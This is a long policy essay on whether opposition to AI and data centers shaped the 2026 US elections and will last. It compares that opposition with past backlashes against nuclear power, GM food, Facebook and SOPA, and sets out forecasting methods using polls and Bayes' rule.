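The sceptical reading of the election is that AI mattered little. Hardly any voters ranked it as their top issue, Democrats gained ground across the country, and operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the vote that messages against data centers were performing poorly. An analysis of advertising and results posted on X found that Democrats who emphasised data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not.

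Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites that analysis but disagrees with its conclusion. It argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out on the issue. It also treats anger about data centers as part of the anger over prices. The analysis also has a simpler problem. If Democrats in difficult races were more likely to use the message, those who used it would have done worse on average even if it helped them.

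Reason overstates its case when it says voters punished Trump and his party for favouring data centers. By the article's own account, Republicans were unpopular on almost every issue, so they could have lost as badly even if they had not favoured them.

The evidence better supports the view that AI mattered where voters could act on it directly. Ballot questions about data centers asked voters to decide that issue, so there is no need to infer what drove their votes. Victories for opponents can stop or delay projects. Opposition also seems to have affected candidates' promises, since both Abbott and Shapiro changed their positions. That influence would not appear in the election results if rival candidates made similar promises.

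To show that data centers changed who won, researchers could compare how votes shifted in places with and without a proposed site:

effect = (Democratic gain near proposed sites) − (Democratic gain in similar places without one)

Suppose Democrats gained nine points near proposed sites and seven points elsewhere. The estimated effect would be two points. That would be enough to change the result of a very close race, but not Ohio's, even if it applied to the whole state. This comparison removes the national swing against Republicans, which affected both groups, but it would miss voters far from any site who blamed data centers for their bills. The estimate could also be wrong if developers chose places already moving towards one party, so researchers would have to check whether both groups had shifted similarly in earlier elections.

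Surveys that question the same people repeatedly would help too. If many voters who planned in the spring to vote for Husted heard about a local project and then voted for Brown, that would be much stronger evidence than asking them in November what had been a factor. A campaign could also randomly choose which households receive its leaflets about data centers, then compare how the two groups said they voted.

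POLITICO's October poll is a poor substitute for these tests because the 47% who said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centers include people who would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

### Whether opposition to data centers is opposition to AI

Some people want companies to keep developing AI but do not want a data center near their home. In CNBC's poll, nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. In the same group, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one.

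TrueDot's list of worries also suggests that many opponents had complaints they might have made about any industrial plant that used as much power. Higher bills, strain on the grid and water use together made up 51% of answers, compared with 15% for harm from AI.

Other opponents do seem to dislike the technology or the companies. Buchanan said people in his focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Hearing that data centers also support GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some participants, since those services already worked. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford who spoke at the same event,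 thought wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers, but he did not dismiss their complaints about power and water.

The election results can't separate these motives. NBC's question combined AI and data centers, and a vote to ban a data center looks the same whether the voter fears for a job or a water supply. Pollsters could learn more by describing the same proposed building differently to randomly assigned groups. One group would read that it was for AI, another that it was for ordinary data storage, and a third that it was a factory using the same land, power and water. If the factory drew as much opposition as the AI building, AI would have little to do with it. If opposition to the AI building were 20 points higher than to the factory, that gap would be a rough measure of hostility to AI itself.

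The answer affects what companies could do about the opposition. A developer that paid for its data centre's power supply and used little water might satisfy a neighbour who worries about bills, but this would not help Denise if her main fear is that the software running there will replace her.

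## Why some earlier backlashes against technology lasted

Americans fought over where to build nuclear power plants decades before they fought over data centers. Some states still enforce laws from the nuclear dispute half a century ago, whereas the anger at Facebook in 2018 barely changed how many people used it. Opposition to genetically modified food and the 2012 protest against two copyright bills also show how differently backlashes can end.

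In these four cases, opponents had the most lasting effect where they only had to stop something, such as a power plant, a new crop or a bill. They achieved less where they needed legislators to restrict a product that people already used. Local burdens, strong organisations and support from a political party also seem to have helped, but none of them explains all four cases.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

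American utilities' orders for new nuclear reactors collapsed several years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to official statistics in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The accident, in which a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down on 28 March 1979, is usually blamed for turning Americans against nuclear power and ending its growth. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades afterward.

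| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors able to operate at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 | 111 |

Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. These were 43% of all those cancelled by 2003. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, give a similar figure of 40% and argue that the industry was already in serious economic trouble when the accident happened.

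In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?*, Koomey accepts that stricter safety rules after the accident delayed some American nuclear plants and made them more expensive, but considers other causes more important when taken together. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year until the early 1970s to around 3% after the oil shocks. By 1975 utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their usual target of 15% to 20%. Interest rates rose to about 20% around the time of the accident, which made expensive, slow projects even harder to finance. Nuclear costs also escalated in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

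Public support for nuclear power partly recovered within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after the accident. In surveys by the polling firm Harris, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, 1 point just after it and 19 points by August. Opponents led twice in the autumn, around the time an official commission reported on the accident, but supporters were ahead by 12 points by January 1980.

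Opposition to nuclear power hardened after January 1980, although a forecaster at the time could reasonably have expected the recovery to continue. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) reports that by March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% were in favour. The cause is unclear. The article says the 1986 Chernobyl disaster turned ambivalence into firm opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports Rosa's view that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, as nuclear weapons built up in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect.

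Even when most people opposed new nuclear plants, far fewer wanted to close existing ones. After Three Mile Island, 23% of Americans in one poll wanted to shut them all and 60% disagreed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In 1999, when only 26% wanted more plants, 45% still supported using nuclear energy (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*). Utilities kept finishing reactors they had started before the accident, and the country's nuclear output nearly doubled between 1978 and 1989. The backlash therefore lasted through a decade in which Americans came to depend more on nuclear power.

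The backlash against nuclear power also didn't need reactor safety to be the country's main problem in order to last. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, from 1977 to 1981, about a third of answers to the "most important problem" question at times concerned energy, according to *What Do You Think Is the Most Important Problem Facing This Country* (2017). But people were worried about high prices and shortages, which were reasons to build power plants.

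### Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

American companies began selling genetically modified (GM) food in 1994, and the first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. That March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. GM crops were unrelated to BSE, but many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them that new foods were safe.

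Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM imports, and by 1999 large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. It then replaced this informal moratorium with strict approval and labelling rules, and since 2015 it has let member countries ban farmers from growing even approved crops. More than half did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow very little GM food, almost all of it one type of maize.

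European concern about GM food appears large or moderate depending on how the question is asked, as American concern about AI does. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey that asked about food risks one by one, 66% of people in the EU said they were worried about GM ingredients. In 2019, when people chose a few concerns from a list, 27% chose GM ingredients. Because the format changed, the surveys don't show how much concern fell. Europe's GM restrictions cover only part of what Europeans consume. European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soy a year, and the meat doesn't need a GM label.

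In the United States, GM varieties made up 17% of soybean acreage in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014, according to the Department of Agriculture. Americans were uneasy about them too. In 2013 researchers at Rutgers University asked people what they wanted added to food labels, and 7% mentioned genetic modification. When asked directly whether GM food should be labelled, 73% said yes. American farmers were growing the crops on a large scale before labelling campaigns became strong, and those campaigns had to change the law to achieve anything.

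### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. People called for a boycott under the hashtag #DeleteFacebook, and Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over two days.

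Many users did react. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, 42% of adult American users said they had taken a break from Facebook for several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. But some would have done so without the scandal, and most of those who left evidently came back or kept their accounts. Pew found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018 and 69% a year later. Worldwide, the number of people using it each month rose from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.32 billion at the end of 2018, and passed 3 billion in 2023.

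The scandal's legal consequences are harder to judge. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. California passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, partly to persuade Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, to withdraw a ballot measure on privacy. He had begun collecting signatures for it before the scandal broke. Europe's main privacy law took effect in May 2018 but had been adopted two years earlier. The scandal probably helped California's law pass, but it did not prompt either proposal. Congress considered several general privacy bills over the following years but had passed none by the end of 2024.

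### The protest against SOPA and PIPA

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have let the government and copyright holders seek court orders against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Early versions would have required internet providers to block those sites. Film studios and record companies supported the bills, but internet companies and digital rights groups said the bills would lead to censorship and make websites responsible for whatever their users posted.

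On 18 January 2012 the English version of Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest against bills before Congress, and thousands of other sites joined it. Google placed a black bar over its logo and collected more than 7 million signatures on a petition. Before the protest, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had counted 80 members of Congress who supported the bills and 31 who opposed them. A day later it counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. By the end of the week, leaders in both chambers had postponed the bills, and neither came to a vote.

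Most Americans were paying attention to other things. In a Pew survey that week, only 7% of respondents, but 23% of those under 30, said they had followed the piracy bills more closely than any other news story. Neither figure measures the share who considered the bills a national priority, which was presumably much smaller.

Attention vanished within weeks, but ten years later Congress had still not passed a law for blocking foreign piracy sites. A different idea in SOPA did become law in a narrower form. In December 2020, with hardly any protest, Congress used a huge spending package to make it a felony to run a commercial service that streams pirated material.

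### The cases side by side

The comparison separates Europe and the United States for GM food, because the same technology met such different fates.

| Case | Trigger | Attention or priority | Organised opponents | Parties | About ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Plans for local plants, then the 1979 accident | Up to a third named energy, but meant prices and shortages | Residents and anti-nuclear groups | Democrats became less supportive than Republicans | No new orders, state restrictions in force, more reactors running |
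| GM food, Europe | Soybean imports in 1996, soon after the BSE crisis | 66% worried in 2010 when asked directly | Environmental groups, joined by retailers | Greens opposed it, and other parties varied by country | Labels required, very little cultivation |
| GM food, US | Sales from 1994 | 7% raised it unprompted in 2013 | Labelling campaigns | Neither party made it a major cause | Most soybeans GM, no required label |
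| Facebook | Newspaper reports in March 2018 | No comparable figure | Existing privacy groups | Both criticised Facebook, for different reasons | Due in 2028, but user numbers had grown by 2023 |
| SOPA and PIPA | Bills introduced in 2011 | 7% followed them most closely | Internet companies and digital rights groups | Opponents in both | No law to block foreign piracy sites |

### How a local complaint becomes a lasting rule

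A backlash can become durable in steps. A proposed project threatens people who live nearby, and they form groups that keep working after news coverage fades. The groups learn which permits, lawsuits or votes can stop the project. A party takes up their cause and passes a restriction. The restriction stays in force because repealing it takes effort and few people are paying attention. American opposition to nuclear power went through most of these steps in some states. But the other cases show that opposition can last without some of the steps and can fail even after completing several.

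#### Visible local costs

People opposed nuclear plants near their homes before they opposed nuclear power in general. In October 1978, five months before the Three Mile Island accident, Harris found that Americans would oppose a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, even though they supported building more plants nationally. A survey soon after the accident found that views on a local plant had barely changed. Resources for the Future suggests that much of the damage to nuclear power's reputation had already happened by then.

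European opposition to GM food does not fit this explanation. A modified soybean looks like any other, most Europeans had no GM crops growing nearby, and nobody could point to a neighbour who had become ill from GM food. Opposition still produced some of the strictest food rules in the world. For a backlash to last, people apparently need to believe that a product could harm them, but the harm doesn't have to be local or visible.

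#### Organisations that outlive the news

Anti-nuclear groups were active long before Three Mile Island. Science for the People's *Prospects and Problems*, an account from within the movement, argues that activists were the first to point out the need for certain safety systems, which then made plants more expensive. It also cites slower growth in electricity use and utility executives' realisation that residents would resist. A movement has reason to exaggerate its influence, but this account allows for the economic causes that Koomey emphasises.

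The movement had this influence without a surge in public support. Three months after the accident, the share of Americans who sympathised with the movement was only about 4 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

Facebook's critics had durable organisations too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, two of the best-known American privacy groups, date from the early 1990s and were still working on privacy when attention to Cambridge Analytica faded. That was not enough to get a general privacy law through Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had also campaigned, much more successfully, against SOPA, so the difference was probably that it was asking Congress to drop a bill rather than pass one.

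#### Points where opponents can block a project

Congress takes no action on most bills, so opponents of SOPA and its Senate companion only had to make the bills too troublesome to pass. But critics of Facebook needed a majority in both chambers to agree on complicated new rules. They also had no permit to challenge, because Facebook was already operating and did not need one.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how much one point of obstruction can matter. By the mid-1980s its owner had spent 12 years and $4.2 billion on it, according to Lanouette in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Federal rules required an emergency plan, but the surrounding county refused to take part because it believed people could not evacuate the island safely. The plant received its full operating licence in April 1989, but it shut down two months later, after its owner agreed to give it up to New York State,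 and never restarted. Opponents also delayed the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which took 17 years and $5.6 billion to complete, but they failed to stop it and it went on to generate power for decades.

Opponents in France had fewer places to intervene, because the national government controlled both energy policy and the main electricity company. Fear of an accident was common there. After Three Mile Island, only 13% of French people agreed that their country was immune from such an accident, according to Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world*. France kept building reactors anyway and eventually got most of its electricity from them.

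In Europe, national governments vote on whether to approve each GM crop, which gave opponents repeated chances to delay approval. Customers can also block a product. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat before regulators had ruled on it, largely because farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse American wheat.

#### Adoption by a party

When parties take different sides on an issue, politicians have a reason to keep raising it. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, studied how the parties divided over racial desegregation. In their model, politicians in Congress change their positions first. Voters then notice that the parties differ and begin to feel differently about them.

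Nuclear power followed a similar but less dramatic pattern. In 2020 the Democratic Party's platform said something positive about nuclear energy for the first time since 1972, according to the American Nuclear Society's *After decades, Democrats' platform endorses nuclear energy* (2020). In 2019 Gallup found Americans split 49% to 49% on using it, with 65% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favour. These figures don't show whether the party led its voters or followed them.

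SOPA had no such party divide. Both parties had sponsors and opponents of the bill, and neither made it a lasting cause. Its defeat held anyway, perhaps because legislators in both parties remembered the phone calls and did not want to face them again. Criticism from both parties is not always so effective. Republicans and Democrats both attacked Facebook after 2018, but many Republicans accused it of suppressing conservative views while many Democrats wanted it to remove more false claims, so their shared hostility did little to help them write a law.

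#### Rules that persist after attention falls

State restrictions on nuclear power are the best example of rules that outlast the concern behind them. Rhode Island adopted restrictions in 1974, California in 1976, and twelve other states later, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026). Some states banned new plants outright, while others required a vote by the legislature or the public.

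In the summer of 1976, California voters rejected a ballot measure that would have banned new nuclear plants. The state still adopted a moratorium that year by amending an existing energy law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. The law allows new plants only once the federal government has approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. The country still has no permanent repository for waste from power plants, so a condition that must have looked temporary in 1976 has kept the moratorium in place.

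No state repealed its restrictions on new nuclear plants until Wisconsin did in 2016, but almost half of the fourteen states with restrictions have since removed them. New Jersey ended a moratorium dating from the 1970s in April 2026 (American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026)). World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still have a moratorium. States became more interested in repeal as electricity demand rose and they sought power sources that did not add to climate change. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reports that AI's demand for power has become an argument for loosening California's moratorium.

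Public opinion has moved as well. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, found 77% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 23% opposed, with only 5% strongly opposed. Those figures include no undecided respondents, so they probably overstate how settled people's views are.

A higher level of government can also override a rule almost at once. Vermont's law requiring labels on GM food took effect on 1 July 2016. On 29 July President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it and let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Labels had wide public support, but food companies preferred a single national rule and persuaded Congress to pass one weaker than Vermont's.

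### Issues that voters grasp by gut reaction

Some disputes may last because people can take a side without learning much. Carmines and Stimson (1980), in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, distinguish "easy" issues, on which voters respond from the gut, from "hard" ones, which require voters to compare policies and work out the consequences. They found that people who voted on an easy issue were no more sophisticated than people who did not vote on issues at all. Almost anyone can therefore use an easy issue to choose a candidate, while hard issues mainly help people who follow politics closely.

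In their account, an easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. Their examples came from the 1972 presidential election, in which desegregation was an easy issue and how to get out of the Vietnam War was a hard one.

Nuclear power can be a hard issue or an easy one. Judging whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work takes technical knowledge, but people can decide without it whether they want a reactor near their children. Opponents of GM food also made a technical subject easier by calling it "Frankenfood", a word people could understand without knowing any genetics.

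In *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, Cizmar (2011) doubts that issues are easy or hard by nature. In 1896 American politics split over whether to base the currency on gold alone or on both gold and silver. The question was highly technical, but it contributed to a major realignment of the parties. Farmers knew they were struggling to repay their debts, and William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate, told them they were being crucified "upon a cross of gold". Cizmar concludes that politicians make issues easy by how they talk about them, though only within limits.

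The theory is hard to use for forecasting. If an issue counts as easy partly because it has been around for a long time, its easiness cannot explain why it lasted. SOPA also shows that an issue can become easy quickly. Few Americans understood how the bills would affect the internet's addressing system, and in December 2011 most had never heard of them. Wikipedia went blank in January, which gave people something to react to.

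A gut reaction doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either, because an issue that angers people can still be hard to legislate on. Facebook users easily understood that a company had taken their data without asking, but it was difficult to decide what the law should say about consent, advertising and data that companies had already collected.

### Demand for regulation as a thermostat

Public demand for action can fall because the government has acted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. He describes the public's demand for more of a policy as the difference between what people want and what they have:

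R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's relative preference, or how much more it wants. Over a year *t*, the change in demand is:

ΔRₜ = ΔP*ₜ − ΔPₜ

Suppose we could score the strictness of regulation from 0 to 100. The public wants 60 and has 30, so R is 30. The government then passes a law that raises strictness to 50. R falls to 10, although the public still wants 60. If an accident later raises what the public wants to 80, R returns to 30. R would also return to 30 if, instead of an accident, a new government cut strictness back to 30.

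Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured demand by subtracting the percentage who said the government was spending too much from the percentage who said too little. A 1% increase in the defense money Congress approved lowered this figure by 2.7 points, after allowing for Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. Across five social areas, including health and the environment, people responded to total social spending, but only by about 0.18 points for each 1% increase. Except on welfare, they generally did not respond to spending on individual programs.

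Wlezien explains that people hear a lot about the defense budget and little about most other programs. A law can lower demand for regulation only if people know about it, so a technical rule that nobody reports may have no effect. However, the evidence concerns spending rather than regulation, and the defense result rests on only 15 years of data.

Polls after Three Mile Island suggest that regulation can satisfy some opponents. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a pause in building nuclear plants until safety questions were answered, while only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Pollsters asked these questions at about the same time, so the answers show how people responded to a promise of regulation rather than to actual rules.

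Later events fit the model less well. The government tightened safety rules after 1979, but opposition to new plants grew during the 1980s. Chernobyl or the fear of nuclear weapons may have raised P*, the level of caution people wanted, which would make this growth consistent with the model. But nobody measures P* directly, so an assumed change in it could explain almost any result. Wlezien avoided this problem for defense spending by using public opinion of the Soviet Union as a separate indicator of how much spending people wanted.

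Demand for regulation can also fall when none has been enacted. Pew found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of large technology companies fell from 56% in April 2021 to 44% in spring 2022, although Congress passed no major law regulating them in that time. People may have become less worried about technology companies or more worried about inflation. Republicans accounted for much of the fall, so distrust of a Democratic government may also have contributed.

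A drop in demand for regulation can therefore mean that a backlash has succeeded or that it has failed, depending on what happened to the law. If strict rules are in force and people have stopped asking for more, the backlash has had a durable effect even though polls show less interest in it. If only the polls have changed, opponents have probably lost their chance for the time being.

### Why four famous cases cannot give a base rate

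People who write about backlashes tend to choose ones that readers have heard of, and a backlash that changed the law is more likely to be famous than one that faded. Suppose there have been 100 backlashes against technology and 20 of them lasted. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 that faded, anyone who estimated the chance of lasting from the remembered cases would get 65% (15 of 23), more than three times the true rate of 20%.

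Forgotten cases can also mislead in the other direction, by making a backlash seem less successful than it was. In the 1970s American consumer groups and unions campaigned against supermarket barcodes, partly because shops wanted to stop putting a price sticker on every item. Barcodes are now everywhere and few people remember the campaign, but Michigan passed a law requiring individual price labels and kept it for more than three decades, until 2011.

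Four cases would be too few to estimate how often backlashes last, even if someone had picked them at random. If three of four randomly chosen backlashes had lasted, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19% to 99%, which includes almost every serious forecast.

Judgment also affects which backlashes count as lasting. The backlash against nuclear power counts if the test is state laws, but much less clearly if the test is whether opponents caused the fall in plant orders. The backlash against GM food lasted in Europe and largely failed in the United States. The ten-year period for judging the Facebook backlash is not over, and the privacy laws that followed the scandal were already in progress before it.

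The explanations have a similar weakness. With five mechanisms and only four technologies, it is easy to find a combination that fits every outcome after the fact. The idea that opponents do better when they only have to block something fits these cases best, but it came from them, so they cannot independently test it. A proper test would start with a list of backlashes compiled without knowing how they ended, for example by including every technology that drew protests reported in several newspapers in a given decade. Researchers would then record whether opponents had a permit, a vote or a bill to block before checking what remained ten years later.

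## How to forecast whether the AI backlash will last

"Will the AI backlash last?" is too vague to forecast. In 2028, New York might still restrict data centers while almost no voters name AI as the country's main problem. Forecasters could then claim to have been right whether they had predicted that the backlash would last or fade. They can avoid this by asking narrower questions, each with a date and a test they agree on in advance.

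### Questions with dates and tests

These five questions cover different ways in which the backlash could last. The thresholds are a matter of judgment.

| Question | Test | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become a national priority? | Technology averages at least 3% on Gallup's unprompted question over four consecutive months before November 2028 | Under 0.5% in six of the seven months to July |
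| Will a state restriction survive? | New York still limits new data centers on 1 November 2028, through its moratorium or a law that replaced it | New York is the only state to have passed a moratorium |
| Will a party commit itself? | The Democratic or Republican platform of 2028 calls for legal limits on AI or data centers | Candidates of both parties called for moratoriums |
| Will voters keep restricting data centers? | At least 20 local contests take place in November 2028, and the restrictive side wins two thirds of them | It won 40 of 41 |
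| Will Congress override the states? | By the end of 2028, a federal law stops states from enforcing their own AI rules | The White House proposed this in March |

If 3% of adults named AI on the Gallup question, that would be a clear break from its present level, but AI would still not be a leading concern. In July 2026, Gallup found that 3% named the war in the Middle East and 12% named immigration.

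The test uses a four-month average because a single poll could reach 3% by luck. Suppose 2% of Americans would name technology in every month until the election. With Gallup's sample of about 1,200, the published figure would round to 3% or more in roughly one month out of five. Over two years of monthly polls, that would almost certainly happen at least once, even though public opinion hadn't changed. The test also needs a rule in case Gallup creates a separate category for AI. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a question on a play-money forecasting site, would add the categories together if nobody could be counted in both, and otherwise use the larger one.

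Small differences in a forecasting question's wording can reverse its answer. One betting market, *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, counts any signed moratorium on data centers in the United States, even if a court blocks it. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists a market that requires limits on products that use large language models, such as a ban on certain uses. In March 2026 its price implied a 32% chance. A data center moratorium would count only in the first market, although a newspaper might call both kinds of law "AI regulation".

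New York's moratorium is temporary and could expire because the state has adopted permanent rules, so the test also counts rules that replace it. For the platform question, a promise of "responsible innovation" should not count as a limit. That question should also cover the possibility that a party writes no platform, as happened with the Republicans in 2020.

### Which indicators to trust

The table ranks seven indicators by how useful they are for forecasting political effects two to four years ahead.

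| Indicator | What it predicts best | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | Whether restrictions will apply after attention falls | Laws can expire, and courts or Congress can override them |
| 2. Votes | How voters will decide similar ballot questions | People who vote against a building may ignore AI when choosing a senator |
| 3. Membership and money | Whether anyone will keep campaigning between elections | A few donors can pay for a campaign that has little support |
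| 4. Priority | Whether AI could affect a national election | Results depend on the question's format, and a crisis can change them quickly |
| 5. Opinion | Which side would win if people had to choose | Most people never have to act on their opinion |
| 6. News volume | What people will post about over the next few days | Coverage follows events and moves on |
| 7. Post volume | Which new complaints may spread | A few users write most posts, and bursts fade within days or weeks |

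Laws are the first evidence to look for because they take effort to repeal, as the long life of state restrictions on nuclear power showed. A governor's order is weaker evidence because the governor or a successor can withdraw it. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas both issued such orders in 2026. Abbott paused approvals for about 1,800 data center projects in September, according to Cupp's *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*. His pause may well outlast his time in office, since the Democrat who beat him had campaigned for a halt.

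Much of the opposition consists of small local groups whose members are hard to count, so the number of projects they stop is a useful substitute for membership. Brookings cites a Data Center Watch count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Some of those delays may be short, and opponents had more to block because developers were proposing many more projects.

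The order would be different for another purpose. A lobbyist who wants to know what Congress will discuss next week should start with the news, and a developer choosing a site should start with local opinion.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a forecast. For example, a forecaster might start with a 35% probability that at least five states will have binding limits on new data centers in November 2030. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

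The first piece of evidence is that opponents won nearly all the binding local votes in 2026. The forecaster gives such a sweep a 90% chance if state limits are coming and a 30% chance if they are not. Dividing 90 by 30 gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The second piece of evidence is that hardly anyone names AI as the country's main problem. The forecaster gives this a 40% chance if limits are coming and an 80% chance if they are not, for a ratio of 0.5.

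The rule works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds before = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

odds after = 0.54 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.81

probability after = 0.81 / (1 + 0.81) = 45%

The local votes alone would have raised the forecast to 62%, and the low priority brings it back down to 45%.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that once we know whether state limits are coming, knowing one piece of evidence wouldn't help us predict the other. That is doubtful here. Opponents won their local votes even though few people considered AI a priority, which suggests that they can succeed even when voters don't prioritize AI. A forecaster who already knows about the votes should therefore give less weight to AI's low priority, perhaps using a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The result is then 56%.

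Overlapping evidence can also make a forecaster too confident. The exit poll in which 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community measures the same hostility that decided the local votes, so it adds little for someone who has already taken those votes into account. Treating each local contest as independent evidence would be a much worse mistake, since the contests took place on the same day and campaigners in one town could copy arguments from another.

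| Evidence | Likelihood ratios | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes and low priority, treated as independent | 3 × 0.5 | 45% |
| The same, with less weight on low priority | 3 × 0.8 | 56% |
| First row plus the exit poll, treated as independent | 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 62% |
| First row plus the exit poll, allowing for overlap | 3 × 0.5 × 1.1 | 47% |
| Ten local contests counted separately, plus low priority | 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 | 94% |

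A forecast depends on the starting probability as much as on the evidence. With the ratios in the first row, someone who started at 20% would finish at 27%, and someone who started at 50% would finish at 60%. Past backlashes give no reliable base rate, so reasonable people can start with very different probabilities and still disagree widely after seeing the same results.

### Jobs, bills, accidents and personal use

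Job losses could make AI a voting issue, but only if people lose work in noticeable numbers and blame AI for it. In July 2026, 44% of adults were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs and 49% about AI's role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). Denise, the hospital receptionist, would probably blame AI if her employer replaced her with a booking system. If the hospital instead stopped hiring receptionists, young people who never got an interview might blame the economy or the president.

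Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, told a *Newsweek* event that rules on AI-related layoffs would be hard to enforce, partly because it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss. Companies might also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A recession with other causes could still increase anger at AI, or it could push AI further down voters' list of worries.

Electricity bills are a steadier source of anger. In the Pew survey, 54% were very concerned about the price of electricity. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, 77% worried that data centers would raise their rates. The rate increases that utilities requested in 2025 were more than double the 2024 total, according to figures from the nonprofit PowerLines cited in InvestorPlace's *When the AI Backlash Will Hit Your Portfolio*. Regulators may not approve all of them, but those they approve could keep people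 angry about their bills into the 2028 campaign.

Concern about prices can change quickly. The share of adults who were very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July, after the United States took military action against Iran. If electricity prices level off, or states make technology companies pay for their own power, one of the main reasons to oppose data centers will weaken. If opposition continued anyway, that would show people had other objections.

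An AI accident could raise public concern faster than job losses or household bills, but that concern may not last. Public support for nuclear power partly recovered within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. Before treating the reaction as permanent, a forecaster should compare polls from before the accident with polls from a year after it, and check whether legislators passed anything in between. Accidents may matter most when legislation is already pending, since legislators can pass it before attention falls.

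Growing personal use of AI may not end the backlash. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Yet Gallup's regular survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement (Gallup, 2026). The change was greatest among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's overall effect, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs.

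Widespread use of AI may still limit what opponents can achieve. People who rely on a chatbot at work would presumably resist a ban on it, even if they oppose a data center nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) divides its survey respondents by how much they use AI. If people in its future surveys become less hostile to AI as they become frequent users, that would be a reason to expect the backlash to weaken.

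### Where the parties stand

In Pew's July 2026 survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. People were much more willing to choose a side on economic policy, a more familiar subject, where 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans.

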